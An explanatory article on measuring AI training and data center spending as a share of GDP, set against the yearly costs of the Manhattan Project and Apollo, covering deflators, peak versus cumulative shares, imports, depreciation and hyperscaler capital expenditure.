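# AI training and data center spending compared with historical megaprojects and national output

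## What does it mean to state a project's cost as a share of national output?

Economists and historians often describe the size of a project by dividing its cost by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. This lets them compare projects from different centuries, such as a canal, a railroad network, a weapons program or, in the 2020s, the construction of computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). Spending on AI has grown large enough that writers now compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and with Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon. These comparisons depend heavily on the accounting method, and two people who agree on every dollar a project cost can still report different shares, one a third of a percent of GDP and the other a full percent.

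Developers create the AI models behind modern chatbots through training runs, long computations that adjust billions of numerical values until a model predicts its data well. Training runs and everyday use of the finished models both take place on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings that provide electricity, cooling and network connections.

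### Nominal dollars, adjusted dollars and shares

The Empire State Building, finished in 1931, cost $40,948,900. That is its nominal cost, the dollars paid at the time. *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, an essay by Officer and Williamson for the economic history website MeasuringWorth, converts the sum into 2011 dollars in several ways. The GDP deflator, which tracks the prices of everything the economy produces, gives about $507 million. The consumer price index, which tracks the prices of what households buy, gives $606 million. A building that took up the same share of GDP in 2011 as the Empire State Building did in 1931 would have cost $8.09 billion.

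The deflator figure and the GDP figure differ by a factor of sixteen because nominal GDP grows with output as well as prices. Adjusting for inflation means multiplying the old cost by the rise in prices since, while holding the share of GDP constant means multiplying it by the rise in nominal GDP. Short's *Tutorial 4*, a beginner's guide on the same website, gives American growth rates from 1909 to 2017 of 6.10 percent a year for nominal GDP and 2.81 percent for the deflator. Over those 108 years, prices rose about twentyfold and nominal GDP about six hundredfold. The remaining factor of thirty is real economic growth, so a project from 1909 looks about thirty times larger by GDP share than by inflation adjustment.

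For this reason the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a country built a dam long ago, a tunnel some decades later and a port this year (all three invented):

| Project | Nominal cost | Rise in prices since | Cost in today's prices | GDP in the year of building | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | $1 billion | 20-fold | $20 billion | $100 billion | 1.0% |
| Tunnel | $10 billion | 4-fold | $40 billion | $2 trillion | 0.5% |
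| Port | $30 billion | none | $30 billion | $30 trillion | 0.1% |

The port is the largest project in nominal dollars, the tunnel in adjusted dollars and the dam as a share of output. Nominal dollars are of little use for comparisons across decades because the differences mostly reflect inflation. For the other two measures, MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* recommends using the deflator or a wage index to measure a project's cost in materials and labor, and the share of GDP to measure its importance to the country, because past economies had less material and labor available. Officer and Williamson also prefer the deflator to the consumer price index for investment and government projects, which makes sense because the consumer price index tracks the prices of things households buy.

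For a large project, the share of GDP measures opportunity cost, the part of a year's output that the country could not use for anything else. The measure makes little sense for small purchases. By the same method, a 7.7-cent loaf of bread from 1931 comes out at $15.20 in 2011 money, and Officer and Williamson warn that this may not be a useful answer. Even for large projects, the share doesn't show that a poor country that spends most of its output on food and shelter gives up more by diverting one percent than a rich country does. Williamson and Cain, in *Defining Measures of Worth*, argue that the present worth of a past sum is ambiguous without a stated context. They find that estimates for a sum from 1800 can differ by a factor of as much as 2,000 depending on the definition used, and they see a case for reporting more than one measure.

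A project's cost and the GDP it is compared with should be in the prices of the same year. Dividing the dam's $1 billion cost by the $100 billion GDP of its time gives 1 percent. A common mistake is to divide its inflation-adjusted cost of $20 billion by that old GDP, which gives a meaningless 20 percent. Adjusting both figures with official "chained-dollar" series, the inflation-adjusted figures that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes, does not help either. BEA, which compiles the US national accounts, warns in its *Glossary* (2019) against using chained dollars for shares, because the components do not add up to the total outside the reference year.

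### Peak-year, average annual and cumulative shares

Large projects take years, so "the cost as a share of GDP" could mean at least three different numbers. The peak-year share is spending in the most expensive year divided by that year's GDP. The average annual share is the mean of the yearly shares over the project's life. The cumulative share is the project's total cost divided by the GDP of one stated year.

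Take an invented project that costs $100 billion over five years in an economy of $10 trillion. Spending runs at $10 billion, $20 billion, $35 billion, $25 billion and $10 billion. If GDP stays flat, the three shares are:

- peak-year: $35 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.35 percent
- average annual: $20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.20 percent
- cumulative: $100 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1.00 percent

The cumulative share is five times the average annual share because the project lasted five years. A program that ran at the same pace for fifty years would reach a cumulative share of 10 percent without straining the economy more in any one year.

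Because economies grow, the cumulative share depends on which year's GDP is the denominator. If nominal GDP rises by 5 percent a year from $10 trillion, it reaches about $12.2 trillion in the fifth year. The cumulative cost is still 1.00 percent of first-year GDP but only 0.82 percent of fifth-year GDP. The peak-year share falls to 0.32 percent and the average to 0.18 percent. The gap would be much wider during fast inflation or wartime growth, so a cumulative share without a stated year is close to meaningless.

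The average annual share depends on when the counting stops. In the flat-GDP example, adding five years of maintenance at $1 billion a year raises the total by only 5 percent, to $105 billion, but cuts the average annual share by almost half, from 0.20 to 0.105 percent. The peak-year share does not change. It is the most robust of these measures for judging how much a project strained the economy, while the cumulative share is better for judging how much the country gave up in all.

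Writers easily mix these measures, and projects with equal dollar totals can still differ widely in annual spending and share of GDP. Fortune (2026) compared $286 billion, one year of private American investment in AI, with the lifetime cost of Apollo in today's dollars and found them about equal. Apollo's cost was spread over more than a decade, so AI spending per year was far higher in inflation-adjusted dollars. But the economy was much smaller during Apollo, so the program's cumulative cost was a much larger share of GDP than that one year of AI investment.

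### Commitments, spending and wear

When a company announces the invented project, a newspaper could truthfully report a plan worth 1 percent of GDP, although first-year spending is 0.1 percent. The $100 billion is a commitment, meaning money promised or contracted for future years, and should be counted separately from money spent. National accountants work on an accrual basis, so BEA records the sale of an asset when ownership passes to the buyer, and the sale of a service when the seller provides it. A contract for chips to be delivered in three years therefore adds nothing to this year's investment. Companies can also cancel, delay or renegotiate a commitment, and two firms may each announce the same building, one as its owner and the other as its future tenant.

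A company's spending on lasting assets is gross investment. BEA measures private fixed investment without deducting depreciation, so the total includes replacements for worn-out equipment as well as additions to the stock. Net investment equals gross investment minus "consumption of fixed capital", BEA's term for the value that assets lose through wear, normal obsolescence and accidental damage.

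The difference between gross and net investment is large for assets with short lives. Suppose a company buys $20 billion of chips every year, and each batch loses its value evenly over five years, or $4 billion a year. Net investment is $16 billion in the first year, then $12 billion, $8 billion, $4 billion and, in the fifth year, zero. The company still spends $20 billion a year, but all of it now offsets the chips' loss of value. If it had spent the same amount each year on dams that last fifty years, net investment in the fifth year would be $18 billion. The chip example fits how Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), three economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, describe AI in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*. They write that each new generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, but that firms must keep investing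 to get the benefit.

This calculation is simplified, since a chip may do useful work long after its market price has collapsed, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing AI with railroads or highways. Gross figures are the right measure of how much of this year's labor, steel and savings a project uses, but they overstate how much of a fast-wearing asset the country will still own in twenty years, compared with a more durable one.

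### A ratio to GDP and a contribution to GDP

If AI investment equals 1 percent of GDP, it is tempting to conclude that AI accounts for 1 percent of what the country produces. That does not follow, and imports are the main reason. The usual textbook formula is

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M),

where C is household consumption, I is private investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. The minus sign misleads many readers into thinking that imports shrink the economy. The FRED Blog (2018), a publication of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a $30,000 imported car to explain why they do not. GDP is a measure of domestic production, and the car's manufacture took place abroad, so it should leave GDP unchanged. The purchase adds $30,000 to consumption, and the subtraction of imports takes the same $30,000 out again.

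The same applies to imported servers. Suppose $25 billion of the invented project's $35 billion in peak-year spending goes to imported equipment. Investment rises by $35 billion, imports by $25 billion, and domestic production by $10 billion. The spending equals 0.35 percent of GDP, while the domestic production it adds equals 0.10 percent.

American data for late 2025 show an even wider gap. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, assembled public indicators of AI investment, which the national accounts do not report separately. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they estimate that spending in the relevant categories added about 0.75 percentage point to growth in the last quarter of 2025. Net imports of AI equipment subtracted 0.61 point, leaving a net contribution of 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the net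 contribution was 0.73 point, out of annualized growth of 2.1 percent, after net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45. The contribution before imports therefore rose from 0.75 point to about 1.18. That increase explains roughly three quarters of the rise in the net contribution, and a smaller subtraction for imports explains the rest.

These Federal Reserve estimates also differ from a ratio because they concern growth, so they depend on how much spending changed from the previous quarter. An industry that stays the same size adds nothing to growth, however large it is. In the fourth year of the invented project, spending falls from $35 billion to $25 billion. The $25 billion still equals 0.25 percent of GDP, but the drop lowers that year's growth by 0.1 percentage point before any correction for imports.

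Adding up company revenues can also overstate a project's share of GDP, because it counts some goods more than once. BEA gives the example of car tires, which count in the tire plant's sales and again in the price of the finished car. The sales of all industries add up to what BEA calls gross output, which came to $29.2 trillion in the United States in 2012, when GDP was $16.3 trillion. Shares of GDP calculated from company revenues can therefore add up to more than 100 percent. AI has a long chain of such sales. If a chip designer sells $3 billion of chips to a server maker, which sells the finished servers to a cloud company for $4 billion, the two firms report $7 billion in sales, but the investment is $4 billion. If the cloud company then rents the servers to an AI developer, adding the developer's computing bill to the cloud company's purchases counts the same machines twice.

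### The choice of denominator

National GDP is the customary denominator, but other totals can be more informative. Here is the peak year of the invented project once more, with equally invented figures for the rest of its world:

| Denominator | Size | $35 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | $50 trillion | 0.07% |
| National GDP | $10 trillion | 0.35% |
| Government budget | $2.5 trillion | 1.4% |
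| Total investment | $2 trillion | 1.75% |

A the share of the government budget that a publicly funded program takes up is a good guide to its political priority, because the program competes with pensions and the army for that money. This measure works badly across long periods, because a government that spends a twentieth of GDP is a very different institution from one that spends a third. Total investment suits a private building boom, which competes mainly with other construction and equipment for lenders, electricians and transformers. World GDP makes sense when a project gets its money and machinery from many countries.

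The spending and the GDP figure also have to cover the same territory. GDP measures what is produced inside a country, regardless of who owns the producer. In BEA's example, American GDP includes the output of a Japanese-owned car plant in the United States but not that of an American-owned plant in Britain. Large technology companies report capital expenditure (spending on assets that last more than a year) for the whole world, so dividing that total by American GDP compares spending that includes data centers in Europe and Asia with the output of the United States alone. For imported equipment, a partial remedy is to use gross domestic purchases, which is GDP minus net exports, or everything that residents of the country buy regardless of where it was made.

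Older studies may use gross national product (GNP), which BEA featured until 1991, instead of GDP. GNP covers production by the labor and property of a country's residents, at home or abroad. The difference between the two is small for the United States, but it can be large for a country where foreigners own much of the industry. The definition of investment has also changed. BEA has treated software as a fixed asset since 1999 and research and development since 2013, so recent investment totals include spending on software and research that older totals left out.

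## Which AI figure should be compared: a training run, a campus or all capital spending?

People who compare AI with a historical megaproject usually pick one of three figures. The smallest is the cost of a training run, which is comparable to the cost of a single product because each run produces one model. A larger figure is the cost of an AI campus, a site with one or more data centers, which is comparable to the cost of a refinery or a power station. The largest is the whole industry's capital spending, which is comparable to the cost of a national buildout such as a railroad network.

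The largest of these three figures is about 1,500 times the smallest. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that Elon Musk's xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, a 2025 model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta together plan about $730 billion in capital spending in 2026.

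| Figure | Amount | Share of US GDP of $33 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One training run (Grok 4) | $0.49 billion | 0.0015% |
| One campus (one gigawatt) | $38 billion, over several years | 0.12% |
| Capital expenditure of four companies, 2026 | $730 billion | 2.2% |

The GDP figure is an estimate for the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate. GDP was about $31.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Its annual growth rate, not adjusted for inflation, was 5.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 percent in the second (BEA's August estimate). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 6.2 percent for the third. Later revisions could change the total by a few hundred billion dollars, too little to affect the comparison.

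### What a training run costs

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million by two methods. The first multiplies the run's estimated 246 million hours on the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The second adds the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the weeks of training, estimated from their purchase price and how fast they lose value as better chips appear. Both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which Epoch AI pieced together from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement doesn't confirm that estimate.

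Both methods measure amortized cost, the part of an asset's price charged to one use of it. But xAI needed the whole cluster before it could train anything. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that the cluster, Colossus in Memphis, has over 200,000 Nvidia chips. If 200,000 of them worked on Grok 4 at the speed of an H100, the run took about 51 days, a small part of the years such chips stay useful.

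The cluster's power needs give a rough estimate of its price. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, 200,000 H100s draw up to 340 megawatts, including cooling and networking. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a data center of that size costs about $13 billion, or 26 times as much as the training run. The per-gigawatt price is for newer equipment and may be too high for Colossus, but at half that price the cluster would still cost 13 times as much as the run.

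After the run, the owner still has the chips and can use them to train the next model or serve customers, or rent them out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent the first Colossus data center and part of the second. A year's rent at the maximum would pay for about thirty Grok 4 runs. The right figure is therefore the purchase price when the question is how much money a company must raise before it can train a large model, and the amortized cost when the question is how much the economy used up on that model.

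Whether some forecasts came true depends on which cost is counted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" (Fortune, 2024). Grok 4's amortized training cost was about a twentieth of that, but the cluster used to train it probably cost close to $10 billion.

Training costs have also grown more slowly than they once did. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated from 45 leading models that amortized training costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, some runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg, a writer who charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database, finds that it rose roughly tenfold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, compared with about eighteenfold at the earlier pace. Developers publish little about their newest models, so the database may lack the most expensive runs.

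OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this partly to a shift toward post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much research spending is left out when only the final training run is counted. Of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Using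 the number of calculations, the speed of the chips and chip rental prices, Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for 23 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. The error margins are wide, but final runs account for a minority of the spending at all three companies.

### Developers' budgets and single sites

The Manhattan Project and Apollo paid for research, failed approaches, factories and staff as well as the finished product. Their closest counterpart is one AI developer's annual budget, most of which probably goes to computing. A training run is far too narrow a match, and the spending of the whole industry is too broad. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That equals 0.15 percent of American GDP. Anthropic spent nearly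 $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

These budgets include the cost of answering paying customers' requests, which has no equivalent in a weapons program. They also consist largely of rent paid to cloud companies, so they overlap with those companies' capital expenditure.

A campus is the natural comparison for another industrial site. The one-gigawatt data center in Epoch AI's estimate costs $38 billion initially and $0.9 billion a year to run. The initial cost equals 0.12 percent of one year's GDP, or an average of 0.06 percent a year if construction took two years. But no large developer depends on one campus. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of combined capacity at the end of 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts worldwide AI data center capacity at about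 29.6 gigawatts.

### Capital expenditure across the industry

Most of the industry total is spending by hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the four largest companies' plans for 2026 as of the end of October. The 2025 column below comes from the companies' own quarterly reports, with Microsoft's figures converted from its fiscal year, which ends in June, to the calendar year.

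| Company | 2025 | 2026 (planned) | 2026 as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | $220 billion | 0.67% |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $195–205 billion | 0.61% |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $170 billion | 0.52% |
| Meta | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | 0.42% |
| Total | about $410 billion | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |

The 2025 total was about 1.3 percent of that year's GDP. The four companies' 2026 plans look realistic. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and to meet the plans they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, after spending over $210 billion in the third. A full year at the third-quarter pace would total about $840 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

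Part of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. If that share holds for the whole year, about $77 billion of Amazon's plan is for spending outside the cloud division, and excluding it leaves $653 billion for the four companies. Some of that pays for ordinary cloud computing, offices and search, and some for data centers outside the United States, but the companies don't separate out either amount in their headline figures.

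A rough correction therefore has to assume how much of the $653 billion is for AI and how much of that AI spending occurs in the United States. If the shares are 85 and 75 percent, the result is $416 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP. Shares of 95 and 85 percent give 1.6 percent, and shares of 75 and 65 percent give 1.0 percent. These domestic figures still include imported equipment. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that such imports again held down AI's net contribution to GDP in the third quarter.

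The four-company total also leaves out Oracle, xAI, smaller cloud companies and the Chinese industry. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, equal to 3 percent of American GDP and almost 1 percent of world output. If 70 percent of that went to sites in the United States, the domestic spending would equal 2.1 percent of American GDP. The popular figure of about 2 percent is therefore reasonable, but only because the AI spending it omits is about equal to the spending it wrongly includes.

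The companies' totals leave out some spending because of how projects are owned. Fitzgerald describes data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, of which Meta will invest only 20 percent. Meta will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029, so it will pay most of their cost as rent.

### Commitments for later years

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. Together these equal 3.3 percent of annual US GDP and more than five times the company's planned capital expenditure for 2026. They include energy and inventory, so some of the money will never be counted as capital expenditure.

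*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Adding this to Alphabet's total would overstate the industry's plans, because Anthropic rents chips from Google and some of Alphabet's purchases presumably provide the capacity that Anthropic has promised to pay for. Spread evenly over ten years, the $800 billion would equal 0.24 percent of today's GDP a year, and over five years 0.48 percent.

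### How short chip lifetimes lower net investment

About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If all four companies had this mix, about $475 billion of their $730 billion would go to equipment that lasts six years.

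If the four companies kept spending $730 billion every year, the $475 billion for servers would only replace worn-out ones from the seventh year on. Net investment could then be at most the remaining $255 billion, or 0.8 percent of today's GDP, and wear on the buildings would lower it further. In 2026, net investment is still most of gross spending, because the equipment now wearing out was bought when spending was much lower. The companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If servers made up the same share of spending in 2024 and 2025 as they do now, and lose value evenly over six years, the servers bought in those two years lose about $72 billion a year, a tenth of what the companies are spending now.

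Six years is an accounting convention, and a chip's market value can fall faster. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30 percent more AI computing power each year. If old chips had to match the new price per unit of computing power, they would lose 23 percent of their value in the first year, compared with 17 percent under an even six-year schedule. After six years, they would be worth about a fifth of their original price. Scarcity can outweigh this decline for a time. Epoch AI reports that AI chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, when developers wanted more computing power than cloud companies could supply.

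Rebuilding the 29.6 gigawatts of AI capacity that the world had in late 2025 would cost about $1.1 trillion, at $38 billion per gigawatt. If servers make up 65 percent of that and last six years, maintaining that capacity would require around $120 billion a year in replacement servers. If they last four years, it would require about $180 billion a year.

### How fast the share could rise

If spending grows by a rate g each year and GDP by a rate n, the share of GDP grows by a factor of (1 + g) ÷ (1 + n) each year. The number of years t until it reaches a target is

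t = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + n)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table starts from 2.2 percent in 2026 and assumes that GDP grows by 5 percent a year, inflation included.

| Annual growth of spending | Years to 5% of GDP | Years to 10% | Years to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.6 | 32.5 | 47.4 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 11.3 | 16.5 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

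The 70 percent row continues the recent trend. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70 percent in 2025, and the four companies' plans imply 77 percent growth for 2026. Expected growth for 2027 is lower. Fitzgerald considers $1 trillion likely for the four companies, which would mean 37 percent growth and a share of about 2.9 percent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also projected more than $1 trillion for 2027, before the companies reported their record third quarter.

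The starting share matters more when growth is slow. Starting from 1.3 percent, the middle estimate for AI spending inside the United States, adds less than two years to every entry in the 40 percent row but more than eleven years to every entry in the 10 percent row.

If spending grew by 70 percent a year, it would be about $8 trillion by the time it reached 20 percent of GDP. Epoch AI argues that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically. If GDP grew by 15 percent a year instead of 5, the formula shows that, at the same rate of spending growth, spending would take 5.6 years to reach 20 percent of GDP instead of 4.6, but would be far larger in dollars by then.

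### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

The best-known forecast of such growth is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It contains two trillion-dollar figures that are easy to confuse. One is the cost of a single training cluster around 2030, which would need 100 gigawatts of power. The other is the whole industry's annual AI investment, which Aschenbrenner expected to reach $1 trillion by 2027, about 3 percent of American GDP. Only the annual figure is comparable with the yearly cost of a railroad boom.

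Aschenbrenner's industry forecast of about $500 billion of investment in 2026 has proved too low so far. The four largest companies alone plan to spend nearly 50% more than that, and Epoch AI's worldwide estimate is close to twice the forecast.

He predicted that the largest cluster of about 2026 would demand one gigawatt of power, have the computing power of a million H100s and cost tens of billions of dollars. This was close. One gigawatt costs about $38 billion, and in May 2026 xAI was aiming to expand its second Colossus site to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s within the year.

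Training clusters have been much less closely tied to individual training runs than their name implies. The most expensive run with a published estimate cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers also use their machines to run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

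Aschenbrenner's price for the 2030 cluster also looks too low. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost $3.8 trillion. A trillion dollars would buy about 26 gigawatts, nearly the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Because chips improve, 26 gigawatts would deliver far more computing power in 2030 than now, so a smaller cluster could still do the work he had in mind. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest developers are planning infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, still less than a trillion for one site.

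On Aschenbrenner's path, total investment reaches about $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would have to grow about 41 percent a year to reach the 2028 figure, slightly faster than Fitzgerald expects the four largest companies' spending to grow in 2027. It would then have to double in both 2029 and 2030 to reach the 2030 figure, which is about 20 percent of American GDP.

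## What did the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost, year by year?

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo cost $25.8 billion over fourteen, not adjusted for inflation. In the years of highest spending, each project cost between 0.4 and 0.5 percent of GDP. That is about a fifth of the 2.2 percent that the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026, and roughly a third of the 1.3 percent estimated above for AI spending inside the United States.

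The Apollo figures below come from Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) rebuilds the program's costs from NASA's budget submissions to Congress, and Apollo11Space's *How Much Did The Apollo Program Cost?* reprints the yearly amounts. The Manhattan Project figures are based on *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service comparison. GDP comes from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*, and federal spending from the Census Bureau's *Federal Government—Outlays and Debt*. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1966 began in July 1965.

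| Fiscal year | Spending ($ billion) | GDP ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Share of federal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project** | | | | |
| 1944 (peak) | about 0.9 | 209.0 | 0.43% | 1.0% |
| Average of 1942, 1943, 1945 and 1946 | about 0.3 | 192.1 | 0.17% | 0.5% |
| Total | 2.2 | | | |
| **Apollo** | | | | |
| 1960 | 0.06 | 519.8 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1961 | 0.30 | 530.9 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
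| 1962 | 0.88 | 568.6 | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| 1963 | 2.00 | 600.2 | 0.33% | 1.8% |
| 1964 | 3.17 | 642.3 | 0.49% | 2.7% |
| 1965 | 3.20 | 688.2 | 0.46% | 2.7% |
| 1966 | 3.33 | 757.2 | 0.44% | 2.5% |
| 1967 | 3.38 | 811.7 | 0.42% | 2.1% |
| 1968 | 3.01 | 870.0 | 0.35% | 1.7% |
| 1969 | 2.45 | 949.4 | 0.26% | 1.3% |
| 1970 | 1.93 | 1,013.7 | 0.19% | 1.0% |
| 1971 | 1.11 | 1,081.7 | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| 1972 | 0.78 | 1,178.5 | 0.07% | 0.3% |
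| 1973 | 0.18 | 1,313.6 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Total | 25.8 | | | |

The arithmetic for the peak years is:

- Manhattan Project, 1944: $0.9 billion ÷ $209.0 billion of GDP = 0.43 percent, and $0.9 billion ÷ $91.3 billion of federal outlays = 1.0 percent
- Apollo's highest share of GDP, 1964: $3.17 billion ÷ $642.3 billion = 0.49 percent
- Apollo's highest share of the budget, 1965: $3.20 billion ÷ $118.2 billion = 2.7 percent
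- Apollo's most expensive year in dollars, 1967: $3.38 billion ÷ $811.7 billion = 0.42 percent of GDP

The $0.9 billion for 1944 is an inference. Stine charts the Manhattan Project's yearly spending but gives figures only for the total and the peak shares, 1.0 percent of federal outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP. A note in the same report dates the peak to 1946, which cannot be right, because federal outlays had fallen to $55.2 billion by then and 1 percent of that is only 0.25 percent of GDP. In 1944, 1 percent of outlays was $0.91 billion, or 0.44 percent of GDP, which is close to Stine's figure. The numbers for 1945 fit about equally well, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a page based on the book *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz, 1998), gives 1944 as the year of highest spending.

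The GDP series also predates revisions that raised GDP for these years by 2 to 4 percent. Using the revised figures lowers Apollo's peak from 0.49 to about 0.48 percent of GDP.

Apollo's peak share of the federal budget was more than twice the Manhattan Project's, although their peak shares of GDP were close, because the wartime government spent 43.7 percent of GDP in 1944, compared with 18.5 percent in 1964. The gap in total cost was wider. Apollo cost 4.0 percent of 1964 GDP, while the Manhattan Project cost 1.1 percent of 1944 GDP, mostly because Apollo lasted almost three times as long. On average, each program cost a little under a quarter of a percent of GDP a year.

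Inflation-adjusted costs are less reliable here than shares. Stine converts the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion into $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Brookings starts from a smaller sum, $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, and gets almost the same figure, but in 1996 dollars. The blog Nuclear Secrecy converts that $1.89 billion into $30 billion in 2012 dollars. The differences come mainly from the choice of price index.

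### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

Most of the money paid for factories. Brookings lists the costs through December 1945 by site:

| Site or purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,188 | 63% |
| – K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| – Y-12 electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | 156 | 8% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | 27 | 1% |
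| – S-50 thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| Hanford, Washington | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's total cost, while Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, accounted for 84 percent. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is hard to separate from the common one, or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. Nobody knew which route would work at industrial scale, so the Army built plants for both. It also built three kinds of uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge. K-25 pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, Y-12 separated uranium atoms with magnets,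 and S-50 used differences in temperature.

The Manhattan Project's mix of costs is closer to that of the AI buildout than Apollo's is. Only 7 percent of Apollo's cost went to building facilities, while two thirds went to rockets and spacecraft, most of which flew once. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford could keep producing after the first bombs were built, much as a computing cluster can train further models. Brookings divides the roughly $20 billion spent by August 1945 (in 1996 dollars) by the four bombs built and gets $5 billion each, but this assigns the plants' entire cost to those four bombs.

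### How secrecy helped the project grow

The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was fifteen times that, and Congress never debated the increase. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, later wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it or visiting its sites. According to Groves and other accounts that Stine cites, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check" in February 1944 while remaining "completely in the dark" about what the money would buy.

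The Manhattan Project could stay hidden because the war budget was so large. The $0.9 billion spent in 1944 was about 1 percent of that year's $79 billion in defense outlays. Over the whole war, the Army's tanks cost three times as much as the bomb. In peacetime, spending $0.9 billion would have been far more conspicuous, since it equaled 2.6 percent of the 1947 federal budget.

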